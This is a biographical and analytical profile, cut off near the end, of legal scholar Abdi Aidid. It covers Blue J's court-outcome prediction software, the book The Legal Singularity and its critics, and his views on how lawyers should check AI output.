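# Abdi Aidid: legal scholar of artificial intelligence and legal prediction

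## Legal training, litigation and the prediction software at Blue J

Abdi Aidid is a Canadian legal scholar who studies how artificial intelligence affects law and the courts. He is an assistant professor of law at the University of Toronto and holds the Canada Research Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice. With Benjamin Alarie, a tax law professor at the same university, he wrote *The Legal Singularity* (2023), which argues that software will eventually remove most legal uncertainty. Before that, he was a litigator and ran legal research at Blue J, a Toronto company whose software estimated how a court would decide a given set of facts. Taki Sarantakis, president of the Canada School of Public Service, said he interviewed Aidid in 2026 because of this mix of scholarship and practice.

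Aidid earned a B.A. at the University of Toronto in 2013 and a law degree (J.D.) at Yale in 2016, according to the National Law Review's *Abdi Aidid*, a short biography from his years in practice. He worked on commercial litigation, white-collar defence and internal investigations at Covington & Burling in New York, then practised at Davies Ward Phillips & Vineberg in Toronto. He also holds a master's degree in law (LL.M.) from the University of Toronto. His faculty profile, the University of Toronto's *Abdi Aidid*, and the biographies posted by Stanford and Blue J give no dates for the Davies post or the master's degree. He moved from Davies to Blue J in 2018, so he seems to have practised for about two years in total.

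In the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Abdi Aidid* (2026), the filmed interview with Sarantakis, Aidid traced his interest in AI to two frustrations. The first was guilt that the people who most needed a lawyer could not pay for one; he could not have afforded his own rates. The second came from teaching legal research and writing part-time at the University of Toronto while still in practice. The students considered good researchers were those who guessed the best search terms for databases such as LexisNexis. He said that finding a case you knew existed was like solving a riddle. At the time, around 2016, he saw little work on the problem beyond a few academic projects.

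### From a student competition to a company

One of those projects was on his own campus. In late 2014 the dean's office asked Alarie to help judge a student competition for new uses of Watson, the IBM computer system that had beaten two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. According to Sorensen's *Big law is having its Uber moment*, Alarie realised while judging that tax law was a good candidate for similar technology because it was complicated and a lot of money was at stake. In 2015 he founded Blue J Legal with two other Toronto law professors, Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon, and a former IBM software developer. By the company's account in Lexology's *Blue J Legal*, it had a prototype that year and an exclusive partnership with the publisher Thomson Reuters within another year.

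According to Aidid, the founders saw that the statistical techniques insurers already used on past data to set premiums and adjust claims might also work on past judgments. In *How artificial intelligence will affect the practice of law*, Alarie, Niblett and Yoon (2018) listed predicting court outcomes among the tasks that had always needed expert human judgement and that software was beginning to affect.

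The theory behind the product goes back at least to 1897, when Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Aidid and Alarie quote the line in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, a set of slides for a 2023 talk, to present prediction as a long-held aspiration of law. In EY's *Revolutionizing law with AI* (2024), a podcast interview with both men, Aidid illustrated the idea with home ownership. Someone who says "I own this house" may have a deed in mind, but the statement matters because a court would probably side with the owner if anyone challenged it. Clients also want predictions, so a person facing an assault charge wants to know how much trouble they are in rather than hear the elements of the offence.

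Holmes's definition of law as a prediction of what courts will do suits an adviser better than a judge, because a judge cannot work out what the law requires by forecasting his or her own ruling. But the case for the software does not depend on the whole theory. It rests on the narrower claim that much of what clients pay lawyers for is a forecast, which is hard to dispute.

### How the software makes a prediction

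Blue J predicted legal outcomes using machine learning, in which software finds patterns in existing data and uses them to classify or predict new cases. *Using Machine Learning to Crack the Tax Code* (Alarie and Griffin, 2022) describes the company's procedure. Staff first pick a legal question that depends on many facts at once and has no clear cut-off. The legal research team, which Aidid had led, then reads the decisions on that question and turns each one into structured data by recording the result and answering a fixed list of questions about the facts. Alarie and Griffin insisted on people for this step because, they wrote, language models could not match trained readers at catching the nuances of a judgment. Data scientists then train several models on the coded cases, holding some back to check how often each model predicts their results correctly.

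Lawyers and accountants who use the software don't see any of this. They pick a legal question, answer the same list of questions about their client, and receive a probability and a list of relevant past cases to read.

Both Aidid and his colleagues have used the example of whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. In US federal tax law, the answer determines who withholds and pays payroll taxes. Contractors also do not qualify for the same benefits as employees, which is why *The use of AI in legal systems* (2023), a study of American and Canadian decisions, examines the question. Since 1987, the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has used a list of 20 factors without fixed weights, which concern control over how the work is done, control over the money, and the type of relationship.

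Suppose that a company has coded 200 decisions on five yes-or-no factors. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) One of the simplest suitable models is logistic regression. It gives each factor a weight, adds up the weights of the factors that are present, and turns the total *s* into a probability:

P(employee) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the weights until the model gives the highest possible joint probability to the results the courts reached in the 200 cases. Then a new case comes in, involving a courier who drives her own van.

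| Factor | Invented weight | Courier | Added to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.2 | | −0.2 |
| Firm sets the hours | +1.2 | yes | +1.2 |
| Firm supplies the vehicle | +0.9 | no | 0 |
| Firm guarantees minimum pay | +0.7 | yes | +0.7 |
| Worker may serve other firms | −0.8 | yes | −0.8 |
| Worker may hire a helper | −1.5 | no | 0 |

The total is 0.9, which the formula converts to a 71 per cent probability that a court would call her an employee. If the contract let her hire a helper, the total would fall to −0.6 and the probability to 35 per cent. A lawyer can therefore see which term matters most before anyone signs the contract. The software would also list the coded decisions closest to her case, and the lawyer would read those before advising.

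In this toy model, a factor adds the same amount to the total whatever the other facts are. In Blue J's models, according to the company, a factor's effect can depend on the other facts. Alarie and Griffin cite a dispute over whether a company was a genuine insurer. Setting premiums by actuarial methods normally counts heavily in the taxpayer's favour, but it counts for less when the money flows in a circle between insurer and insured.

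Changing a few facts can reverse the model's prediction. *Turning Standards into Rules Part 1* (Alarie, 2018) opened a series of articles on predicting tax outcomes, and in the third part Alarie ran the facts of *Ramirez v. Commissioner* through the model. Juan Ramirez, a radio host and station manager, had found his own sponsors and reported $82,000 from them as freelance income. The IRS argued that he had earned it as an employee of the broadcaster Univision. The model gave 95 per cent for independent contractor, which matched the Tax Court's ruling. Alarie then changed the facts so that Univision decided when and where Ramirez met sponsors and required weekly reports, and the figure fell to 66 per cent. When Univision also chose the sponsors, the prediction changed to employee, at 68 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is not a forecast, because the court had already ruled, and Alarie does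 not say whether the training data included the case.

Alarie and Gardhouse (2021) applied the same method to Uber drivers in California. Under Uber's old contract, they put the likelihood that a driver who worked part-time, and also for competitors, was a contractor at 60 per cent. The likelihood rose to 83 per cent for a driver who used all the new freedoms in a January 2020 contract, which let drivers set fares and hire others. Uber also backed Proposition 22, a ballot measure, to keep its drivers contractors under state employment law. The measure's guaranteed minimum pay and expenses lowered the likelihood of contractor status for federal tax purposes to 67 per cent. When its healthcare benefits were included, the model predicted employee status, with a likelihood of 65 per cent. The method is most useful to an adviser in a case like this, because few people would have guessed that winning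 the vote could weaken Uber's position in tax law. The percentages are a model's predictions for hypothetical drivers, and there are no rulings to check them against.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Blue J published several accuracy figures, which are hard to interpret without knowing how each was measured. Sorensen reported an early company claim of more than 90 per cent, with no method given. Alarie and Griffin reported that the models agreed with the courts 94.7 per cent of the time on average across the tax questions on the platform, with no published US tax model below 90 per cent. They describe testing on held-back cases in the same article but do not say that the 94.7 per cent comes from that test. For the worker model, Alarie and Gardhouse claimed 97 per cent agreement "over the entire database of decisions", which appears to include the cases used to train the model. Models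 nearly always do better on those cases than on new ones.

The meaning of an accuracy rate also depends on how evenly the outcomes are split. The worker database held 361 federal cases, of which 183 found the worker to be an employee and 178 a contractor. Someone who always answered "employee" would be right 50.7 per cent of the time, so the 97 per cent rate, even if inflated, reflects real patterns in the decisions. By contrast, the courts and the IRS accepted only 5.8 per cent of attempts to assign income from services to another taxpayer, by Blue J's count, so someone who always answered "disallowed" would be right 94.2 per cent of the time. An average agreement rate across many questions mixes hard questions with easy ones like this one.

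An agreement rate also counts a correct prediction made at 51 per cent the same as one made at 99 per cent. A client deciding whether to settle needs the percentages themselves to be accurate, so that about 70 in 100 of the cases given 70 per cent come out as predicted. Alarie and Griffin give no figures on that. They report that customers disagreed with the predicted outcome less than 2 per cent of the time, but this measures how often customers objected, and they had usually come to the software because they were unsure of the answer.

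Researchers elsewhere have had mixed results with similar methods. *JusticeBot* (2023), a paper on legal tools for laypeople, describes an earlier project in which the same researchers coded the facts of landlord-tenant decisions and trained a model on them. The model had difficulty predicting new cases. The paper also mentions another group's model that predicted with high accuracy whether a worker was an employee or a contractor, so success in one area of law is weak evidence that a method will work in another.

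### Where prediction fails

The most obvious limit is the small number of past cases. Twenty yes-or-no factors allow just over a million combinations, and Blue J had 361 worker cases from 95 years of litigation. Almost every new client therefore presents a combination that no court has considered, and the model has to estimate from cases that are partly similar. This works tolerably where there are many decisions on similar facts, but badly for a new kind of job.

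The decisions are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Most disagreements settle or never become lawsuits, so they leave no judgment to code. Alarie and Gardhouse thought it likely that many workers whom firms treat as contractors would turn out to be employees if anyone contested their status. The near-even split in their database may only mean that people litigate the close cases and drop the obvious ones. Better prediction could make the sample even less representative. Alarie told Sorensen that two sides who both know the likely result have more reason to settle, and every settlement leaves one fewer judgment for future training data.

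Coding cases also introduces errors, because a model has only the answers to the questions on the form. Aidid gave EY an example from outside the courts. Arkansas had replaced officials with an algorithm to decide which disabled people should receive home care, and the questionnaire asked about foot pain. An amputee could truthfully report none and so appear to need less help.

The law also changes, and a trained model keeps predicting outcomes under the old law until someone updates it. When a court's ruling differed from a Blue J model's prediction, staff examined the case to see whether it was an outlier or a sign that the law had shifted, and they added new decisions to the data. This is sensible, but it corrects the model only after the law has changed. A single appeal ruling can overturn the reasoning of a hundred earlier cases on the day it comes out, but it adds only one row to the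 data.

Bias is the limitation Aidid has stressed most. A model that learns from past rulings will reproduce any prejudice that shaped them. He asks people to imagine that the US Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, trained a credit tool on its own records. Because the agency once practised redlining, the refusal of loans in Black neighbourhoods, the tool would routinely give African American applicants lower scores. He calls this a predictive mirror, and he warns against adjusting the software and then treating the underlying injustice as resolved. The problem is worse for legal prediction than he describes, because accuracy is measured by agreement with the courts. A model that correctly forecasts unfair rulings is therefore rated as accurate, and the unfairness can't be detected from its agreement rate.

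### His roles at the company, and its move to generative AI

Aidid joined Blue J in 2018 as director of legal research, after Alarie described the job to him over lunch, and later became vice-president of legal research. In 2021 he took a full-time post in the law faculty, according to Stanford Law School's *Abdi Aidid*, but he remained involved with the company. The University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity*, a news article that predates the book of the same name, calls him an innovation specialist at Blue J. In May 2023, Dropbox's *Law professor Abdi Aidid on how AI could transform the legal system* described him as a strategist on its leadership team.

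It is unclear whether or when that role ended. Blue J's website still lists him as "Strategist, Legal Innovation" on a page with figures from September 2026, but his entry may be out of date, since it also says he is currently visiting at Yale, a post he held in 2024–2025. Sarantakis introduced him in July 2026 as involved with the company, while Aidid spoke of his work there in the past tense. None of these biographies mentions pay or shares. Either way, readers should weigh his praise of predictive tools, especially from the years up to 2023, as coming from someone who helped build one and still had a position with the firm that sold it.

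Blue J's software directly addressed Aidid's frustration with guessing search terms, because users described facts instead of choosing keywords. It could affect his other frustration, the cost of lawyers, only indirectly. Blue J's customers were lawyers and accountants, and a firm that spends fewer hours on research may lower its bills or keep the savings.

Blue J has since moved its main business to generative AI, meaning models that learn from large bodies of data to produce new text or images. In 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT, it launched a generative AI tool for tax research, which it now calls its flagship product. It raised another round of investment in August 2025 and says that more than 6,000 firms use the platform. Aidid compares machine learning to a sculptor who can carve a fine swan from a block of ice, but never one bigger than the block, whereas generative AI can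 add ice. In his example of a public benefit, machine learning compares an applicant with past recipients to estimate whether she qualifies, and a generative model can also draft her application or the official's decision.

The change affects how people can check the work. A prediction that a court will call a courier an employee is right or wrong once the court rules, so a company can count its errors over many cases. A page of tax research has no single result to compare it with, so an adviser who relies on it has to check it against the statutes and rulings.

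## The Legal Singularity, written with Benjamin Alarie

Alarie coined the phrase "legal singularity" in 2016, in an article of about twelve pages in the *University of Toronto Law Journal*. He predicted that AI would eliminate legal uncertainty in practice. He told EY that some readers were enthusiastic, while others were angry at the suggestion that technology might affect the content of the law. The criticism persuaded him and Aidid to defend the idea at book length. They worked on *The Legal Singularity* for four years, and the University of Toronto Press published it in July 2023.

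In interviews, Alarie usually makes the forecast, while Aidid talks more about what people would gain and what could go wrong. On 3 Geeks and a Law Blog in March 2023, Alarie said that the cost of predicting a legal outcome would "essentially vanish" because computing was getting cheaper, legal records were going digital and algorithms were improving. Aidid told Dropbox that he and Alarie were "not endlessly optimistic", and he told *Canadian Lawyer* that they deliberately chose the word "can" in the subtitle, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, because progress is not inevitable. He thinks the spread of AI through the law is unstoppable but leaves open whether people will be better off for it. Alarie can sound surer ("the law is going to become complete"), but he told the University of Toronto that the legal singularity is better understood as a continuing process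 of improvement than as a destination.

### What the authors mean by complete law

Harrison, in *Book Review*, quotes the book's definition of the legal singularity as "a stable and complete legal order" that can resolve practically all legal uncertainty in real time and on demand. Aidid and Alarie call this condition functional completeness and say that under it "practically any legal question will have an instantaneous and just resolution". A machine that instantly and correctly forecast unfair rulings would not meet the definition, because the resolutions must be just. Better prediction alone therefore cannot bring about the legal singularity.

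Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 4)*, part of the company's summary of the book, describes complete law as law that balances competing public goals well, applies reliably to each situation, and reaches people with few mistakes. It would be far more complicated than today's law, and citizens would still campaign to change it. Aidid told EY that knowable law is not the same as simple law, because complex economies need complex laws and simplifying those laws can weaken them. He hopes for something in law similar to satellite navigation, which lets a driver cross an unfamiliar city without anyone removing streets from it.

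The name comes from the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI can improve itself in a runaway process and transforms all of society. Aidid told the hosts of 3 Geeks that the legal version is much narrower and concerns only the law and its institutions, not fields such as radiology or transport.

### From better prediction to fairer law

Aidid and Alarie argue that law today is uncertain, expensive and unintelligible to most people. They think much of this is a failure of prediction, since people cannot find out beforehand how the law applies to them. In their account, AI makes prediction better and cheaper, so lawmakers can specify the law more finely and people can know it before they act. This is fairer because a person's legal position depends less on whether they can pay an expert.

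Few people dispute the starting point, that legal systems are expensive, slow and unequally accessible. Even Markou (2026), who rejects the whole programme in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, accepts this.

The claim that the trouble is mainly one of prediction is harder to support. Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 7)* attributes high fees partly to large corporations outbidding ordinary people for lawyers' time, which no forecast would stop. A tenant who knows she would win still has to file a claim, turn up and collect the money. Alarie himself says that uncertainty about facts, as well as law, drives litigation. If the landlord says the heating worked in January and the tenant says it didn't, someone has to decide which account to give a prediction tool. Aidid also concedes that some ambiguity is desirable, since legislators cannot anticipate everything.

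AI improves prediction where there are many similar decisions, as Blue J's worker model suggests. But the trends Alarie lists are mostly about computing, and much of law has too few judgments to learn from. Wolfgang Alschner, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who also has a post in computer science, made this point in *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?* (2023), published in the *Ottawa Law Review*. He contrasted legal data with traffic data, which anyone can observe and collect in bulk.

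He also had a deeper objection. The legal singularity promises "hard" predictability, or certainty, but a statistical model that classifies four out of five workers correctly offers only the "soft" predictability of a good lawyer, who makes a best guess at what a court will do.

Aidid and Alarie have a partial answer, because they write of the *practical* elimination of uncertainty, and a 95 per cent forecast is good enough for many decisions. But this answer does not help with close cases. If half the judges in a city would call a courier an employee and half would not, her chance of being ruled an employee is 50 per cent until she knows which judge she will get. More data cannot improve that forecast, because the uncertainty is in the law itself and only a change in the law can remove it.

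### Rules, standards and microdirectives

Aidid and Alarie want to change the law. At present, lawmakers mostly choose between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, sets out in advance what people must do. With a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably safely, a court decides afterwards what was required. Drivers can see the speed limit on a sign, but 100 is too fast in fog and may be needlessly slow on an empty road. The duty to drive reasonably safely suits all conditions, but a driver may learn exactly what it required only after a crash.

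To get around this trade-off, Aidid and Alarie draw on a 2017 article by the legal scholar Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, one of Blue J's founders. Lawmakers with enough computing power could use dynamic rules, which change with conditions. For example, an electronic speed limit sign might show 80 in heavy rain. Lawmakers could also use microdirectives, precise commands that a machine derives from a general legal aim and tailors to one person's circumstances. In the same rain, a newly licensed driver's dashboard might show a limit of 65, while a driver with a clean record of twenty years might see 85, so each would know her own limit in advance. (These speed limits are invented examples.)

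To calculate either number, someone has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one avoided crash. Legislators who write "reasonably safely" never have to specify that figure, but microdirectives would require it. Whether voters ever saw the figure would depend on who chose it, and they probably would not if an engineer set it during development.

This example also relies on a different sort of forecast from Blue J's, since a machine that sets speed limits needs a model of crashes, whereas Blue J modelled courts. Alschner noticed that many of the book's examples involve predicting events in the world, where data are plentiful, and he wished Aidid and Alarie had separated these from predictions about law, for which the case is weaker. The distinction matters to the whole argument because success at forecasting crashes is little evidence that judges can be forecast, and a legislature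 cannot learn what limit to set from a good forecast of judges.

Alarie proposes to connect the two by modelling how judges have filled gaps in the law before. He told EY that such a model could answer unforeseen questions on demand and make the law "close to airtight". But its answers would be estimates of what a judge would say. A legislature or court would have to give them legal force before a citizen could rely on them as law.

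Alschner was surprised that the book has so little on logic-based systems, in which people write legal rules directly as computer code. Canada's government has tested this approach. It gives clear, certain answers, which suits the goal of fully specified law better than statistics do, but coding the rules is laborious, and often impossible where the law is messy. Fixed income thresholds for a benefit are easier to code than a word like "reasonable". A legal system on the book's model would probably need both methods, with the choice between them depending on the statute.

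### Judges, legislators and the public

Aidid and Alarie expect judges to use AI for research, expert evidence, settlements and sorting cases, according to Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 6)*. As the easier disputes settle, the ones that reach trial would increasingly depend on contested values. Aidid welcomes this, and told EY that courts should be kept for "tough, sticky situations". For the more distant future, he and Alarie imagine a network of human judges, humans working with AI, and fully automated systems. They also discuss brain-machine interfaces for judges. In the 3 Geeks interview, they wanted people to audit machine decisions for a long time, because law involves mercy, empathy and fair procedure.

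Judges would also have to explain any difference between their decision and the software's prediction. This would put pressure on them to agree, because a judge who disagreed would have to write a justification and might invite an appeal. If more judges then followed the software, its measured accuracy would rise, and nobody could easily tell whether the model had improved or judges were deferring to its predictions.

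Legislators would use AI to draft bills and, as Aidid told Dropbox, to "optimize legislation and law for the social outcomes that we want". Software can help estimate a bill's effects, but people disagree about which outcomes they want, and Aidid and Alarie leave that argument to politics.

The goal for the public is universal legal literacy. People would first be able to recognise that a problem is legal, then understand the relevant law, and finally use that knowledge, for instance to negotiate a contract. Aidid and Alarie describe legal advice as what economists call a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after paying for it. This lets lawyers both decide what clients need and sell it to them. AI could reduce that power by making a second opinion cheap. But people who can't judge a lawyer's advice will often be unable to judge a machine's, and the law would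 be more intricate under Aidid and Alarie's plan than it is now, so people would depend on the tool much as they once depended on the lawyer.

Alschner thought generative AI might do more for legal literacy than anything before it, and he was surprised that a book from 2023 barely mentioned it. Aidid and Alarie had done most of their work before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they discussed generative AI in an afterword. Alschner also found the book vague about the role of humans. He asked who the law would be for if a factory's machines adjusted its emissions to rules that government software updated and enforced. Aidid and Alarie's goal of legal literacy assumes a person who wants to know the law, but Alschner's factory would not need such a person.

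### Where bias comes from

The last step in the argument, from more precise law to fairer law, depends on the data the machines learn from. Aidid and Alarie divide the dangers by source. "Reflection and amplification" problems begin in society, and software repeats or spreads them, as when racially biased arrests feed a system that predicts crime. "Techno-epistemic" problems come from the technology itself or from its use in law, as when a model omits crucial data.

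Aidid and Alarie want society to fix social problems at their source, so they oppose altering data to offset discrimination, which they call algorithmic affirmative action. Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 9)* gives their two objections. The data are already so distorted that nobody knows how large the correction should be, and altering them prevents researchers from testing a tool's predictions against the real record. Aidid and Alarie instead propose designing systems that take in more social context.

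The division is useful for deciding who should fix what, but many cases fall on both sides of it. A developer who uses arrests as a stand-in for crime has made a technical choice that brings social bias into the model. The objection to altering data is also weaker than it looks, because a developer can keep the original records, publish the model's accuracy on them, and report separately what the correction changed. A family that is refused a mortgage because of a biased model needs a remedy this year, and reforming the housing market will take much longer.

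### The case against computable law

Some legal theorists object to the project. *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, Deakin and Markou's opening chapter in their 2020 collection *Is Law Computable?*, described the legal singularity as a complete legal system under a superhuman intelligence. Aidid's narrower definition does not require a superhuman machine, so it avoids part of their criticism, but their main objection does not depend on such a machine either.

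Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou accept that machine learning can imitate the way appeals correct past errors, but they deny that it can stretch an old concept to cover new facts, and so change the concept, as judges do. The labels on the photographs used to train a cat-recognition program don't affect which animals are cats, but whether a courier is an employee depends partly on what courts decide, because they shape the category while applying it.

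That denial now looks wrong, since language models write arguments that extend precedents to facts no court has considered. The point about categories holds up better, because a machine's argument, however good, changes the law only when a court or legislature adopts it.

In their chapter on critics, Aidid and Alarie say that Deakin and Markou, Pasquale in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), and others think law has an essence that nobody can quantify. They find this view elitist. They reply that anyone who calls legal reasoning an experiment forgets the litigants whose life, liberty or property is at stake. They cite evidence from US federal courts that conventional reasoning already produces predictable injustice, particularly for women and people of colour. They also say that computational law works from established rules and facts, as any other legal reasoning does.

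Markou answers that they have misread him, because his objection was always to the process. He has a point, since two tribunals could start from identical rules and facts, yet only one might hear argument, give reasons and allow an appeal. His 2026 paper builds on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw law as a system that continually renews itself through its own decisions. People still expect others to obey a rule after someone breaks it, and slow procedures give them time to contest and revise the rule. Markou argues that if continuously updating commands replaced these rules and procedures, the result would be a control system that still uses the vocabulary of law.

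Whether such a system counts as "law" is partly a matter of definition. Markou's claim about power is more troubling, and a reader can accept it without accepting Luhmann's theory. Judges' discretion would move to the people who choose the training data, set the thresholds and handle the exceptions, and a citizen cannot easily appeal against them. The driver whose dashboard shows 65 would have to find out why before she could object. But slow procedures protect only those who can afford to use them, which is Aidid's complaint about the present system. Markou's objection is strong against automated courts and microdirectives, but much weaker against a tool that a tenant uses to learn her likely rights.

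Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, argued instead from the rule of law, under which citizens should be able to foresee how the state will treat them and the law should apply generally to everyone. Aidid and Alarie reply that even lawyers struggle to find out what the law is, so the predictability Weber wants to protect hardly exists. They add that tax law and negligence already treat people differently according to their circumstances. Their reply on predictability is fair as a comparison with the present, but their reply on generality is less convincing. A taxpayer can look up the bracket above hers and ask whether the difference is fair, while a driver with a personal speed limit may have nobody to compare herself with.

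### Reception, and Alarie's next book

Alschner's review was favourable overall. He called the book a thoughtful, well-researched roadmap and welcomed its optimism because lawyers tend to see the risks of technology before the opportunities. He also liked its comparison between law that drifts away from society's needs and the alignment problem, computer scientists' term for the risk that an AI's actions depart from its makers' intentions. He wrote that none of his criticisms undermined the book's main argument. That is true if the argument is that AI could make law much easier to know, but his distinction between soft and hard predictability is a more serious objection than he allowed if the argument is that statistical prediction can bring the law close to certainty.

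Harrison, a librarian at Canada's justice department, praised the book's structure and examples but thought it might have done better to cover fewer topics in more depth. According to Alarie's website and the book's own, *The Legal Singularity* won a 2024 PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers and made the shortlist for the Donner Prize, which honours Canadian books on public policy.

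In 2026 Alarie published *Superjustice* with Samuel Becher, a law professor at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. Aidid is not an author. The publisher's description in TaxProf Blog's *Becher & Alarie* (2026) starts from familiar complaints about backlogged courts and unaffordable lawyers, but it also faults the law for being too rigid, whereas the 2023 book mainly faulted it for being too uncertain. University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *Superjustice* describes the remedy as a "dynamic, responsive framework" in place of one-size-fits-all law. This sounds close to dynamic rules and microdirectives, so Alarie seems to have kept the method and shifted the emphasis from certainty to adaptability. The two aims can conflict, because the more often the law adjusts, the less anyone can know today about what it will require next year.

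## Teaching at Toronto and his account of how lawyers should use AI

Since joining the University of Toronto's Faculty of Law full-time in 2021, Aidid has taught civil procedure, torts, privacy law, and law and technology. Civil procedure is the rules for running a non-criminal lawsuit, including who may sue, what each side must disclose, and when a judge may decide without a trial. He is due to teach the introductory civil procedure course in the winter term of 2026–27. According to the faculty's *Civil Procedure*, the course concentrates on the reasons for the rules, which must reconcile a plaintiff's wish to be heard with a defendant's wish to avoid needless litigation.

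A University of Toronto Faculty of Law handbook also names him as the instructor of a course on privacy and data governance. The course covers generative AI, facial recognition, predictive analytics and technical safeguards such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can pick out one person's record. He has also led a workshop called *Privacy's AI Problem*, which started from the observation that governments have regulated AI mainly through privacy law, even though AI has strained privacy law perhaps more than any other field of law.

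Aidid set out how lawyers should work with AI in *Toward an Ethical Human-Computer Division of Labor in Law Practice*, a 2024 essay in the *Fordham Law Review*. He begins with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Roberto Mata sued the airline, claiming that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, Mata's lawyers filed a response citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had not read any of the cases he cited. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two of the lawyers $5,000. He wrote that the fake citations alone might have caused less trouble, but they had "doubled down" instead of admitting the problem.

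Aidid thought the affair was less dramatic than the headlines suggested, since the lawyers had simply failed to check ChatGPT's output. They had also chosen the wrong tool, because an ordinary search of a case database would probably have been enough.

### Why he rejects definitions and categories of AI

Aidid thinks lawyers would not avoid the same mistake by finding a legal definition of AI and taking extra care with anything that fits it. One US federal statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This covers a huge range of software, but leaves unclear whether a single contract-review application counts as a "system". Courts could settle such questions over time, but a law firm has no equivalent way to clarify what the definition means for its work. Legislators also write these definitions with new technology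 in mind, so older tools that pose the same risks may not be covered.

Rule-makers could instead sort AI by purpose, such as health care or law, or by type, such as generative AI or robotics. Narrow categories are clearer, but rule-makers would have to foresee what developers will build next, and developers and users could change their behaviour to stay outside a category.

Aidid's more basic objection is that legal ethics rules address harm. Most US states base their rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and regulators mostly act after someone complains. A lawyer who leaks a client's secrets breaches a duty whether the leak happens through a chatbot or an email. He therefore thinks a rule about language models would be as out of place as a rule about email programs.

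This is persuasive, but it raises the question of why lawyers need any classification of technology, including his. He answers that a good one helps them anticipate problems. He also suggests that regulators could write technology-specific rules for predictable tools, for instance by giving lawyers credit for "maintenance hours" spent auditing their software. This suggestion is in tension with his claim that the choice of tool is irrelevant under ethics codes.

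### The spacebar and the doorknob

Aidid divides technologies into deterministic and probabilistic ones instead of offering definitions. A deterministic technology gives the same result each time it gets the same command. Pressing the spacebar in a word processor moves the cursor about a quarter of an inch, and turning a doorknob releases the latch. If the cursor doesn't move or the door won't open, the user knows at once that something has failed. Such tools can also be complex, and Aidid's examples include a self-driving system that brakes at every stop sign, provided it can fully observe the road and its signs.

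The output of a probabilistic technology can vary even when the input does not. When a lawyer asks a generative tool for a brief, the tool determines the structure, the wording and what to include. The lawyer does not have an exact result in mind, or they would have written the brief themselves. The brief might be poor, serviceable or excellent, and it might also contain invented cases. Aidid argues that these failures are much harder to spot than a mechanical fault such as a stuck doorknob.

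He concludes that lawyers should tolerate more error from probabilistic tools. He argues that this is safe because "processual" errors, made while completing a task, differ from "ultimate" errors, in which a lawyer fails in a duty. If an AI tool drafts a contract clause that gives a party the wrong rights, that is a processual error, no worse than a mistake in an early draft. It becomes an ultimate error when the lawyer passes the clause to the client. In *Mata*, the cases ChatGPT invented were processual errors until the lawyers cited them in a court filing.

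### Working with software as with a junior colleague

Aidid wants lawyers to treat generative AI the way they already treat fallible colleagues. He describes a senior lawyer who asks a junior for a memorandum on standards of review, the tests that appeal courts use to decide how closely to examine an earlier ruling. The junior will find cases the senior has never read, so the senior cannot fully judge the memorandum without going through the same material. Instead, the senior relies on past experience with the junior, the firm's hiring process, and colleagues who might catch mistakes. The senior is still responsible for the result and should check it before it reaches a client or court.

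The comparison works well for responsibility but less well for trust, because much of what reassures the senior lawyer has no close equivalent in software. A junior who invents a case risks their career, and one who is unsure can say so. A careless junior's memorandum often looks careless, whereas a language model can describe an imaginary case as fluently as a real one. Aidid concedes that it may be impossible to check an AI tool's reasoning against its sources when the tool has drawn on more material than anyone could read.

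His legal support for the comparison is also weaker than it looks. He cites Model Rule 5.1(c), which holds lawyers responsible for a subordinate's breach if they ordered or knowingly approved it, or if they were supervisors who learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A lawyer who never opens the cited cases may not know about the problem, and so may fall outside this rule. Judge Castel relied instead on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure when he faulted one of Mata's lawyers for doing nothing to check the filing. Lawyers' responsibility for what they file seems a firmer basis for the duty to check AI output than their supervision of juniors.

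Aidid told Dropbox in 2023 that a lawyer who simply handed a client a ChatGPT printout would be "professionally negligent". He said that AI would not replace lawyers, but that lawyers who used it would probably replace those who didn't. He expected it to take over drudgery such as searching for precedents and reviewing documents, leaving lawyers more time for strategy and advocacy. He compared lawyers' adoption of AI to accountants' adoption of Excel.

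He based that claim partly on what the technology could "currently" do, and the models of 2023 were far weaker than today's. Accountability is now the better reason for keeping a lawyer involved, because a court can fine or suspend a lawyer who misleads it. But that only justifies keeping the lawyer who signs the brief, not everyone who used to help write it. In his 2026 interview with the Canada School of Public Service, Aidid said that much of the disruption was falling on junior white-collar jobs. This particularly concerned him as a Black man, because scholarships, interview coaching and similar efforts had been designed to get people from vulnerable communities into those jobs. Losing junior jobs is also a problem for his own approach, because senior lawyers learned to spot a bad memorandum partly by writing memoranda. A firm that stops hiring juniors will eventually run short of people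 who can check the software.

Some people have no lawyer to do the checking. Aidid suggested to Dropbox that courts could provide terminals where someone with a landlord-tenant dispute, for example, could type in a grievance and have generative AI turn it into a formal complaint. This would remove a barrier, but a tenant can confirm only the facts, so the court or the tool's designers would have to take responsibility for getting the law right.

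### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

The distinction between deterministic and probabilistic tools is meant to help lawyers recognize where errors will be hard to see, but it works less well for a language model set to give repeatable answers. A language model writes one fragment of text at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, then normally picks one partly at random. An engineer can make it always pick the most likely fragment instead, so that the same question gets the same answer, at least under controlled conditions.

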